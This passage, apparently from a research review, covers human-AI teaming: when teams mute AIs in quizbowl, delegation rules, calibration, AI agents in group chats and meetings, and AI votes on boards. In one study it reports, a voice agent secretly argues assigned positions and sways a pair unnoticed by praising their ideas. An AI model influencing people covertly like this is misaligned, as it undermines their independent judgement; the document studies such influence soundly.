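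In the 2025 figures, teams that seemed confident in their first guess were right about 78% of the time, so committing to it would earn an average of 7.8 points. Unsure teams were right about 4% of the time, so committing would earn them 0.4 points. If they looked and were then right about as often as an AI was in those cases, 73.4% of the time, they would average 3.7 points. Teams were unsure on about half the parts, so looking only when unsure would earn about 5.7 points per part, or 17 per bonus, compared with about 13 per bonus for never looking.

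A price of this kind protects right answers, because a confident team has no reason to consult an AI that might persuade it to change them. It also encourages people to work harder on their own answer. But confident teams were wrong about a fifth of the time, and under the 2026 rules they would usually not find out that their AIs disagreed. A free alert could tell them about the disagreement without giving away the answer.

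The price is also the same for good and bad advice. The rules list no option to pay for only one AI's answer, so a team that wants its better AI's answer apparently has to see the other one's too. A team that had muted an AI for poor answers would do better if it could leave that AI's advice hidden, or at least see it last.

The point for abstaining is probably too small to bring back many "I don't know" answers. Suppose a team has looked and found only one plausible answer, which has a chance *p* of being right, and nobody has the right answer if this one is wrong. Answering is worth 5*p* points on average and abstaining is worth 1 − *p*, so the team should abstain only if *p* is below one in six. In the film experiments with money at stake, a mistake cost as much as a right answer earned, so people should have declined to answer whenever *p* was below one half.

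Those penalties made people more careful, but not enough to make up for the AI's bad advice. Participants who had to ask for the advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was involved, and 4.5 when each question came with a reminder of the money at stake. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, but people without any AI were right 27% of the time.

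## Muting by topic, by confidence or by case

A team could also limit when an AI may act, rather than mute it completely. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that depend on topic and difficulty instead of a single on/off switch. They didn't test such controls, but simple arithmetic suggests how much a team can lose by using a single switch.

Suppose an AI is right on 85% of its literature buzzes and 40% of its music buzzes, and would buzz first on ten questions in each subject. The fallback value is 4 points per question, so the AI needs to be right 60% of the time to match that.

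| Setting | Points on literature | Points on music | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI active | 77.5 | 10 | 87.5 |
| Mute it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Mute it on music only | 77.5 | 40 | 117.5 |

Overall, the AI is right 62.5% of the time, slightly above the break-even rate. A team that can only mute it on every topic or none should leave it active, but would score 30 points less than a team that could mute it on music alone.

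To gain those points, the team must find out that the AI does badly on music. If it starts from Beta(7, 3) and keeps a separate record for each topic, its estimate for music will take about five buzzes, on average, to fall to 60%. By then half the music questions have been played. With ten narrow topics instead of two broad ones, the AI would buzz only twice on each, and the team would learn almost nothing about any of them in one game. Narrow topics therefore need a record from earlier games. Gor and colleagues also recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject.

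The 2025 tournament needed topic controls less than most settings would, because each game had a single theme. The 2026 option to bar a computer from interrupting is already a rough control by difficulty, because it stops the AI from answering during the early, harder clues.

### Rules that people write

In *conditional delegation*, before an AI starts work, people write rules for where it may act. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried this on content moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, because there are too many comments for a person to approve each of the AI's decisions. They had once let a version of their model report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones. Shutting it down also stopped the correct reports.

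To write a rule, a person searches for a word, reads comments that contain it and sees which ones the AI considers toxic. If the AI's verdicts look right, the person adds the word to a list. From then on, the AI may report a comment only if it contains a listed word and the AI considers it toxic.

In the experiment, 240 people recruited online each had to write at least ten rules. A quarter of them saw no AI verdicts and wrote plain keyword rules, which report every comment that contains a given word. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the AI's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, on which the AI was much less accurate.

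On the Wikipedia comments, a larger share of the AI's reports were correct when people's rules restricted it than when it worked alone, and the restricted AI also did better than plain keyword rules. On Reddit, the restrictions again improved the AI, but it still didn't beat the keyword rules. A few slurs were such reliable signs of a toxic comment that the AI's verdict added little.

A stricter confidence threshold would not have made the AI reliable on Reddit. Even among comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, 42% of its reports were wrong. Its confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy on unfamiliar material, but people could still find words on which it was fairly reliable.

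### Rules that software finds

People don't always notice where an AI goes wrong. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe their earlier study, in which only half the participants could correctly describe an AI's strong and weak areas, and those who could performed better. The researchers' newer method finds and describes these areas automatically.

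They first record how people decide without the AI, and when people rely on the AI if it is available. An algorithm then represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers. It searches for clusters of cases in which people would do better to change their habit of relying on the AI or ignoring it. A cluster must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must suit most of the cases in it.

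Next, a language model describes each cluster in words. The algorithm looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model uses them to revise the description. The result is a rule that people can learn in a training session. For example, the rule might be to ignore the AI on foggy roads.

This training made people 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy images, but made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions. On the exam questions, some participants got no training and saw only a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, which made them less accurate.

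People made all the final decisions in this study, so the rules covered when to adopt the AI's advice, not when the AI could act. A team could instead enforce such rules by muting the AI in its weak areas, so that people would not have to remember and follow the rules themselves. The method may have failed on the exam questions because people forgot the rules or didn't follow them.

### The more confident party decides

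A topic rule, such as one for music, treats all questions on that topic alike, though an AI may answer some reliably and only guess at others. The *higher-confidence rule* works case by case. The person and the AI each give an answer and a confidence level, and the team uses the answer given with more confidence.

*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule with 100 people and analyzed data from 80 of them. Participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. A simulated AI, also right 70% of the time, then gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 4.

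For about half the participants, the AI tended to be more confident when it was right, while for the others its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Nguyen and colleagues call these AIs well and poorly calibrated, although they measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The higher-confidence rule was right 75.0% of the time with the well-calibrated AI and 70.5% with the poorly calibrated one. Confusingly, the study also gives a figure of 64.3% for the rule with the well-calibrated AI, compared with 60.2% when people made the final decision. The lower figures probably cover only the trials on which the person and the AI disagreed. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer in 49% of trials and disagree in 42%. Picking the right side in 64.3% of the disagreements would give an overall accuracy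 of

49 + 0.42 × 64.3 = 76%,

which is close to 75.0%. By the same calculation, an overall accuracy of 70.5% means that with the poorly calibrated AI, the rule picked the right side in only 51% of disagreements. The team might as well have tossed a coin.

The poorly calibrated AI also did more harm when people made the final decision. With the well-calibrated AI, people corrected a wrong answer almost four times as often as they gave up a right one, but with the poorly calibrated one they did both almost equally often.

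Nguyen and colleagues also combined the poorly calibrated AI's answers with those of all the participants. The more accurate member of each pair did slightly better alone than the pair did under the rule, because the AI's misplaced confidence overrode correct human answers. (They report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic of 1.15 is small enough that it could easily be chance.)

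The quizbowl AIs had the same weakness. When players and AIs disagreed in 2025, the AIs' stated confidence predicted the right answer little better than chance. Gor and colleagues therefore recommend putting different AIs' confidence on a common scale. Even then, the rule would suit bonuses better than tossups, because an AI can buzz on a tossup before anyone has asked its teammates how sure they are.

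Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the rule will help. Suppose a player and an AI both answer the same 20 questions:

| | Player's confidence | Player's right answers | AI's confidence | AI's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten questions | 70% | 5 | 60% | 6 |
| Last ten questions | 70% | 9 | 80% | 8 |

The player and the AI each get 14 questions right, and each is perfectly calibrated overall. But the higher-confidence rule uses the player's answers on the first ten questions and the AI's on the last ten, and gets 13 right. The opposite choice would have gotten 15 right.

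### A model that assigns each case

The rule fails in this example because the player's 70% is an average over two quite different sets of questions. *Learning to defer* uses a separate model to estimate how likely the person is to be right on each particular case. If *x* stands for everything the system can observe about a case, the model gives the case to the person when

P(person is right | *x*) > P(AI is right | *x*),

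and otherwise the AI answers. In practice, the AI's own confidence usually serves as the right-hand side. To learn the left-hand side, the model needs past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove how finely this model must be calibrated. Suppose it sorts cases into groups and correctly estimates the person's average accuracy in each group. Its assignments are then the best possible if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is more likely to be right with cases where the AI is more likely to be right.

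If the model puts all 20 questions in one group, its only estimate of the player's accuracy is 70%, and it makes the same bad choices as the higher-confidence rule. With two groups of ten, it estimates the player's accuracy at 50% and 90% and makes the better choice for both. The AI's confidence is enough to distinguish the groups here. Nalisnick and colleagues show why it helps to give the assigning model that confidence as an input, which most systems of this kind don't do.

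The groups need to be narrower when the person's expertise is narrower. A single group for opera is too broad for a player who knows German opera but not Italian opera. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that narrowing the groups can defeat the purpose, because a model that could track an expert's knowledge closely enough might make the expert unnecessary.

If the person relies on information that the system can't observe, the system may be unable to make the best assignments, however much data it has. Suppose a doctor and an AI read scans that the system can't distinguish from one another. The AI is right on 75% of them. The doctor is right 95% of the time when she knows the patient and 45% of the time when she doesn't, and she knows half the patients. The system estimates her accuracy at 70% and gives every scan to the AI. Giving her the patients she knows would raise the team's accuracy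 from 75% to 85%, but the system can't identify them. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. In the example, the simplest remedy is to let the doctor claim the cases she wants.

### Automating a case or assisting a person

People can also decide with an AI's help, which may make their decisions better or worse. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky work out when an AI should decide a case itself and when it should only assist a person.

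Their cases are statements that are either true or false. The AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and they correct this figure beforehand so that it is well calibrated. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *A*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. The AI should decide if

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *A*(*x*),

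and otherwise a person should. This is the break-even rule for a task in which a wrong answer costs nothing extra, with the assisted person as the fallback.

With this approach, a designer only needs to measure *A*(*x*). If people ignore the AI or stop trying when they see its prediction, *A*(*x*) already reflects that. The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the system chose which cases to give them.

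#### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. They also saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access.

When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they knew or found out things that this probability didn't reflect. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability.

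In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on a new group of people, who each judged 40 statements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No prediction for the individual statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
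| People | One of three probabilities: low, middling or high | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | No prediction for the individual statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of the statements, slightly more than people who made every decision with its help. Dividing the cases was more accurate than either and took less than half of people's time. For every policy, the accuracy the researchers predicted from the first experiment was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

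In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probability on the cases that people decided raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. On the quizbowl bonuses, accuracy rose by 39 points after players saw the AIs' answers. The difference makes sense because the fact-checking AI had already decided the cases on which it had useful information. If a team mutes an AI only when it is unsure, the advice that remains may help very little.

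#### Why people did worse than the AI

Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' view of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be more suspicious of outside advice.

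People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This did little damage overall, but the accuracy of people's own information fell by an estimated 2.7 points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

#### A stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

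Sol is probably better than these figures suggest. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the database's own label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. But the participants were members of the public, and specialists might still add more to a model like Sol.

### Who should hold the switch

Software decides who handles each case in Agarwal and colleagues' best policy, while people decided when to mute in the 2025 tournament. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compares people who could hand cases to an AI with an AI that could hand cases to people.

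The researchers asked 449 people to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. Some participants could press a button to hand a photograph to an image-recognition AI, without seeing its answer first. To test the reverse, where the AI hands photographs to a person, the researchers paired the AI with each of the other participants after they had labelled all 100 photographs themselves. The AI's label counted if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's label counted.

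| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could hand photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI's choices were close to ideal, since even perfect assignment would have produced only about 90% accuracy. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. When people made the choices, they were less accurate than the AI alone, and their small improvement over working alone could be due to chance.

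People couldn't tell which photographs were too hard for them. They handed over more of the easier photographs that other people often got wrong, but their choices among the harder ones were unrelated to difficulty.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether a better strategy would help. The researchers advised one group to keep only the photographs they were certain about. For another group, the system applied this rule automatically. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the advice and 2.7 points higher with the automatic rule than in a group that had neither, but both groups were about as accurate as the AI alone. The explanation is that people's sense of certainty was not accurate enough. Reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain the result, because people mostly followed the advice.

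The AI's average confidence was 76.9%, almost exactly its accuracy, an advantage that many unreliable AIs lack. If it had reported 90% confidence for every photograph, it would have decided them all without any help from its human partners. A team that wants to mute an AI because it is overconfident needs to correct the AI's confidence before using it to decide when to mute, or use a separate model trained on the AI's record.

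The pairing was also artificial, because nobody worked through only the photographs that the AI had left to people. Such work might discourage people or make them concentrate harder. Agarwal and colleagues' second experiment did give people only the leftover cases, and their accuracy was close to the prediction, so this is probably not a serious problem for short tasks.

Both experiments were about individual cases, but people seem to do better with broader decisions, such as which topics to keep an AI away from. Lai and colleagues' participants found useful rules, and quizbowl teams muted more on the topics where their AIs did badly. People can also use information the software doesn't have, such as what a player has read recently.

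Teams may also have reasons besides accuracy to mute an AI. A quizbowl player might reasonably want to answer the literature questions even if the AI would score more points on them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, found that participants valued doing some activities for their own sake. They also treated how much work an AI should do and who should make important decisions as separate questions. The study recommends letting users set limits on an AI's autonomy and choose where it must ask for approval.

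On tossups, people would have to set the limits beforehand and leave the individual buzzes to software. The team could bar its AI from music questions before the game and let it buzz on literature questions only when it meets a corrected confidence threshold. The captain could still mute the AI completely if the threshold proved wrong. Nobody has tested this combination against a single on/off switch.

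## Speaking and voting rights in group decisions

In a discussion, an AI acts by speaking and, if the group allows it, by voting. Voting gives it a share of the action right, because each vote counts towards a decision that binds everyone. Speech is only advice, but it takes up time and attention, so groups often want to limit it too.

The word "mute" can mislead here, because muting an AI in quizbowl is equivalent to taking away its vote in a meeting but letting it keep talking. An AI without a vote contributes only advice, so silencing it amounts to excluding it, unless the group can still read what it would have said.

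### Turning down a talkative agent

*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes two brainstorming experiments on how much an AI should talk. The researchers added an agent called Koala to group chats in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Six groups of three IBM employees spent three minutes on each of three topics, such as what to give away at a customer conference. They had no AI in the first round. In the second, Koala replied only when addressed, and in the third it could also join in uninvited.

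The language model behind Koala drafted a reply to each message and scored the draft's value to the conversation from 0 to 100. Koala posted the reply if the score passed a threshold. The model was bad at working out whom a message was meant for, so the researchers added fixed rules that made Koala always reply when someone named it and stay silent when someone named another participant.

Koala produced 73% of the ideas in the two rounds that included it, but only a third of the groups' top ideas. If that third is a share of the top ideas from all three rounds, Koala produced about half of those from the rounds that included it. Nobody preferred to work without Koala, and 13 of the 18 participants liked the version that waited for a request best. One participant compared the version that spoke uninvited to a "pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate". Another said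 they would choose that version if they could temporarily disable it. Every group used it last, so tiredness may have added to the complaints, but every group complained about interruptions.

Nine months later, 14 of the participants returned to try a new Koala with a settings panel that any member could use at any time. They could choose between the two versions, adjust the score a reply needed for Koala to post it uninvited, move replies into side threads, and shorten long messages. They rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, and no group switched to the version that waited for a request, even though most people had preferred it before.

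The controls can't explain all of the improvement, because the researchers had also given Koala a newer model and told it not to dominate. Participants already found it better in the first brainstorm of the session, before they had seen the panel. Two of the settings worked differently from what people expected. A "high" threshold made Koala speak less, since a reply needed a higher score, but one participant assumed that high meant more interaction. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but found that looking through the threads distracted them more.

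From both experiments, Houde and colleagues drew up a list of what a group might want to control:

| Question | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| When does the agent speak? | Only when addressed; after a long pause; only if its reply scores high enough; never while someone is typing |
| What does it contribute? | Shorter or longer messages; a formal or friendly tone; conventional or wild ideas |
| Where does it contribute? | In the main conversation or in a thread |
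| How do people change its behaviour? | A settings panel; a request in the chat; a choice of role or persona |
| Who may change it? | Anyone; an administrator; a majority of the group |

Several participants thought that Koala should wait until people had started. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) found the same preference in teams listing the possible effects of AI systems. Teams with AI help listed 48% more effects of a chatbot companion than human-only teams did, though the help didn't improve the results for a more specialised system. Participants still wanted to develop their own ideas before using the AI, and one worried that "it can influence us". Delaying the agent at the start may therefore be more useful than limiting how much it says later, and nobody has to make a decision about it during the discussion.

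### Inviting an agent in and sending it out

A control doesn't help much if people are reluctant to use it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners who held three video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa, about a school's signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. Without telling the pairs, the researchers had given Lisa a position to argue for in each discussion.

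Each pair worked with the AI, Lisa, in three modes. In *roundtable* mode, Lisa sat at the virtual table, could raise a hand with an audible ping, and could speak whenever the conversation paused for three seconds. The pair had no button to stop it. In *peripheral* mode, Lisa sat outside the table and could only raise a hand silently until someone pressed "invite". Either person could then press "remove" to send it back out. In *breakout* mode, Lisa was absent from the shared room, and each person could visit it alone in a private room.

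The peripheral mode was the most popular, but few pairs used all its features. Most invited Lisa in earlier than they had meant to, often out of curiosity when they saw its raised hand. They then kept it in for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. One participant said that "sending her out didn't really feel worth it". Removing Lisa took one click, but it could start an argument with the other person ("Why'd you kick her out?"), and people often gave way to avoid one.

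In the roundtable mode, which had no remove button, people managed Lisa by talking to it. They told it to wait its turn, in one case with "Hold your horses", and ignored its objections once they agreed with each other. In the peripheral mode, people could remove Lisa, but some kept arguing with it after the pair had already agreed. The remove button was thus less effective than blunt instructions at controlling Lisa. It may have helped in another way, since participants with strong views reported checking Lisa's contributions for errors more in the peripheral mode than in the breakout mode.

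The breakout mode gave people the most control over when they heard from Lisa, but most went in with a specific question and came back with whatever supported their own side. In one pair, both people separately asked Lisa for help defeating the other's argument. Few people challenged Lisa in private, and its influence often went unnoticed. One pair had agreed on cultural experiences for the course but returned from their rooms talking about trade, because Lisa had praised their ideas and added its own to them.

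Participants' ratings of how much Lisa influenced the final decision didn't differ significantly between the modes. People can't report an influence they don't notice, so these ratings are weak evidence about the breakout mode in particular. The three modes also differed in both Lisa's visibility and the users' control, so it's impossible to say which mattered more.

### An agent that waits for the group to correct itself

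Software can also decide when an agent should keep quiet. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice agent that follows a meeting and can consult a shared document, such as a contract or research paper. The agent answers direct questions. Otherwise, it speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact that the document can settle and nobody corrects the mistake.

After each remark, a language model checks whether the discussion has such a problem, and a second check looks for a correction by the participants. Jarvis speaks only if the problem is found at least twice with no correction in between, and only if it can cite a sentence from the document. It then waits for about two seconds of silence before speaking, and stops if someone talks over it for half a second.

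The researchers tested this on artificial conversations about 180 research papers, containing planted mistakes and unanswered questions. When the scripted speakers corrected themselves or answered their own questions, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. It stepped in on 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected mistakes. Many of the mistakes it missed were facts borrowed from another paper, which it couldn't check against its own document.

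In live Zoom meetings with 23 participants, 163 of Jarvis's 164 interventions were at least partly correct, and 85% came within two turns of the problem. Jarvis and the participants together resolved 74% of the planted errors, but we can't tell from this figure how many the participants would have caught without help. Jarvis also needs a document that contains the right answer, so it could correct a sales figure at a board meeting but couldn't judge whether the company should enter a new market.

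#### Asking before speaking

An agent can also watch the discussion, offer to help, and step in only if someone agrees. One of Koala's users suggested this, and Jarvis has a mode in which it raises a virtual hand and speaks only after someone says something like "go ahead". Participants preferred this to having Jarvis speak directly.

When an AI has to ask before speaking, people decide whether to let it, but the request still distracts them. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants noticed the AI agent Lisa's raised hand even without a ping, and invited it to speak earlier than they had planned. If an agent is often wrong, each raised hand is another small distraction, and the group can't tell from the hand whether the point is good.

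If nobody calls on Jarvis within 60 seconds, it lowers its hand and discards the point. This keeps stale remarks out of the conversation, but the group loses the advice. A written list of discarded points would preserve the advice. Koala's threads suggest that people may find it tiring to follow two conversations at once, so it would probably be better for the group to read the list once, just before it decides. In the Jarvis study, 21 of 23 participants liked having the cited source on screen, which suggests that a list with page references would be easier to use than one with only claims.

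### What a vote adds

People can ignore anything an AI says, but its vote still counts toward the decision. Suppose two people and an AI decide yes-or-no questions by majority. Each person is right 75% of the time and the AI 55%, and their mistakes are independent.

- Both people are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of questions, and the AI's vote changes nothing.
- Both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, and again the AI's vote changes nothing.
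- They disagree on the remaining 37.5%, and the AI decides.

The committee is therefore right on

0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.55 = 76.9% of questions.

If the two people worked without the AI and tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would be right 75% of the time. Using the AI's vote instead of the coin raises their accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Using the vote of a third person as good as the first two would raise it by 9.4 points.

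Most people who disagree don't toss a coin, though. If they talked it over and reached the right answer in 70% of their disagreements, they would be right on 82.5% of all questions, and letting the AI decide would lower their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. By the same break-even rule as for the quizbowl buzzer, the AI should have the casting vote only if it is right more often on the questions they disagree on than the people would be without it.

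When two people differ in skill, a committee that uses an AI's vote to break ties can also be less accurate than the better person alone. If one person is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, both are right on 45% of questions and they disagree on another 45%. If the AI is right on 55% of those disagreements, the committee is right on 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 69.8% of questions, compared with 75% for the better person alone.

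#### When mistakes are not independent

The AI's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how it votes when people disagree. In each row of this table, the AI is right on 55% of all questions and each person on 75%, but the questions the AI gets wrong differ from row to row.

| Where the AI does well | AI right when both people are right | AI right when they disagree | AI right when both are wrong | Committee right |
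|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 55% | 55% | 55% | 76.9% |
| On questions people find easy | 70% | 35% | 40% | 69.4% |
| On questions that divide people | 42% | 75% | 52% | 84.4% |

The second row could describe questions with a misleading detail that fools the AI and one of the two people. The AI then sides with the mistaken person about two times in three. The third row describes an AI that has unusual knowledge but makes silly mistakes elsewhere, which the two people outvote. Before giving an AI a vote, a group should therefore look at its record on past disagreements rather than its overall record.

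The people's mistakes may also overlap. If they read the same briefing and always agree, the AI's vote never changes the outcome and the committee is right 75% of the time.

#### Two AIs and one person

Adding a second AI to a committee with one person lets the AIs outvote the person. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time and each AI is right 55% of the time. If all three make independent mistakes, the majority is right on 67.4% of questions, and the AIs outvote a correct person on 15%. If the AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, the person's vote never changes the result, so the committee is right on only 55% of questions and the AIs outvote a correct person on 34%. Two votes from the same model should therefore count as one.

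#### A voice can do more than a vote

In the committee of two people and one AI, the AI can't outvote the people when they agree, but it can persuade them to change their answer. On 25% of questions, both people are right and the AI is wrong. If the AI talks them out of their answer on a tenth of these, the committee's accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points. If it is equally persuasive when it is right and both people are wrong, the committee regains only 0.3 points. The net loss of 2.2 points is larger than the 1.9 points gained by using the AI's vote instead of a coin toss to settle disagreements between the people.

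Taking away a persuasive AI's vote may therefore change little, much as muting a quizbowl AI changes little on questions where people defer to its advice. If its arguments are the problem, the group could ask everyone to record a vote before the AI speaks. The two people could still change their votes, but they would have to do so openly.

### AIs on committees and boards

Researchers have tried giving AIs equal votes. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) set up three-member committees of two people and an AI to rank English essays. The AI, which a researcher secretly operated, could discuss and vote like the others. Participants valued what it said, but it played a secondary part despite its equal vote, because it couldn't fully follow the discussion or build on it. Hu and colleagues (2024) went further by having people share equal votes with two AI teammates, which could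 outvote them.

Two companies have given AIs different roles on their boards. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2024 that an AI called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer without a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025 that its AI, SKAI, had become a voting member of the board.

| | Observer | Voting member |
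|---|---|---|
| Example | Aiden Insight | SKAI |
| Can inform the directors | Yes | Yes |
| Can change the result if no director changes their mind | No | Yes, if the vote is close enough |
| What the board can take away | Its advice | Its vote, its advice or both |

A single vote rarely decides the outcome on a large board. Suppose eight people who are each right 75% of the time vote independently, and an AI is the ninth member. The AI's vote decides the outcome only when the people split four to four, which happens on 8.7% of questions. Directors who discuss a question before voting probably split evenly less often. But the AI's analysis could sway directors on every item, whether the AI is an observer or a member.

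Giving an AI a vote still affects who is responsible for a decision. Directors who follow an observer's bad advice have made the decision themselves and can be asked to defend it. If an AI breaks a tie, half the directors voted against the result, and the AI can't be held accountable for it. A board could avoid this by recording the AI's vote but counting it only when it wouldn't change the result, but then the AI would in effect be an observer.

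A committee of two people and an AI also needs a tie-breaking rule before it takes away the AI's vote partway through. The three always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question, but the two people alone may not. In the earlier example, they would deadlock on 37.5% of questions.

### Who may silence the AI

Quizbowl's 2026 rules give the captain the power to mute the AI mid-game. Many groups have no captain, and their members may disagree about whether the AI is helping. In the six groups that used Koala, any member could change its settings, but a member took the initiative in only one group. That person consulted the others first but still worried about having intruded on a teammate, who didn't mind.

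Participants suggested several alternatives for who could change the settings. One thought only a few people should be able to adjust them, as with an office thermostat. Another thought anyone should be free to change them in a small, informal group, but that a large channel needs an administrator. A third proposed putting each change to a majority vote. A participant from another group worried that many people in large groups could miss notices about changes because they don't read every message.

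The rule a group uses affects how often it silences the wrong AI. Suppose three members judge independently, and each wants to silence a bad AI 70% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. In the last two columns, members act on only half of these wishes, out of politeness.

| Who decides | Silences a bad AI | Silences a good AI | Bad AI, polite members | Good AI, polite members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
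| The captain | 70% | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Any one member | 97% | 49% | 73% | 27% |
| A majority | 78% | 10% | 28% | 3% |

If everyone is frank, a majority vote misses fewer bad AIs and silences fewer good ones than a captain does. But politeness weakens majority voting the most, because two people have to overcome it at once. Letting any member act catches nearly every bad AI but also silences many good ones. That is acceptable for a two-minute silence, which does little harm if it is a mistake, but not for removing an AI's vote for the rest of the year. In practice, members hear the same mistakes and form similar opinions, so the three rules would differ less than they do in the table.

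Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study were very polite to the AI, Lisa. They thought of it as a co-worker, let it finish, and invited it to speak during lulls because ignoring it felt rude, even though they knew it wouldn't mind. Part of the pressure to be polite came from the other person in the room. As one participant explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans."

Johnson and colleagues recommend giving people ways to signal, without negotiating, that they don't want to hear from an agent. They also recommend that agents withdraw by themselves when people stop engaging with them. The signal could be a private button that silences the agent for a few minutes once two members have pressed it. If the button didn't show who had pressed it, nobody would have to defend the decision. Automatic withdrawal would suit groups that find it easier to invite an agent than to dismiss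 one, as most of the pairs in their study did.

### How an AI changes the way people treat each other

An AI can also affect a group without persuading anyone. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. As Graffius (2026) recounts in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the AI talked the most but contributed the least new information. The students who worked with it responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

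Graffius, a management consultant, points out that the teams with an AI had only two people, and that smaller groups behave differently anyway. A comparison with pairs of students who had no AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of group size. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not have caused the students to feel less valued. The AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a fixed role, and a quieter or better-informed one might have done less damage.

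*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) offers stronger evidence that the AI itself is the cause. In two randomised experiments, exposure to an AI changed the language people shared, what they paid attention to, how they understood the task and how close they felt to each other. This happened with AIs of different quality, which suggests that replacing a bad AI with a good one wouldn't prevent it. Limiting how much the AI speaks might prevent it, but only if the effect depends on the amount of exposure.

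*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes ethics discussions between several people and several AI participants. People directed many of their questions and criticisms to the AIs rather than to each other, even though they rated the AIs' contributions lower. They also felt less social pressure and found it easier to say what they really thought. A group that silences its AI to get people talking to each other again could therefore miss some of its shyer members' opinions.

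A group that wants both could give the AI a limited time to speak. Members could, for example, try out their arguments on it for ten minutes, then discuss the question among themselves with a written summary of the AI's main points. None of these studies tested such a schedule. Researchers could switch the AI off halfway through in some randomly chosen groups and measure how quickly people go back to answering each other.

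## Warning without acting in cars, cockpits, clinics and software

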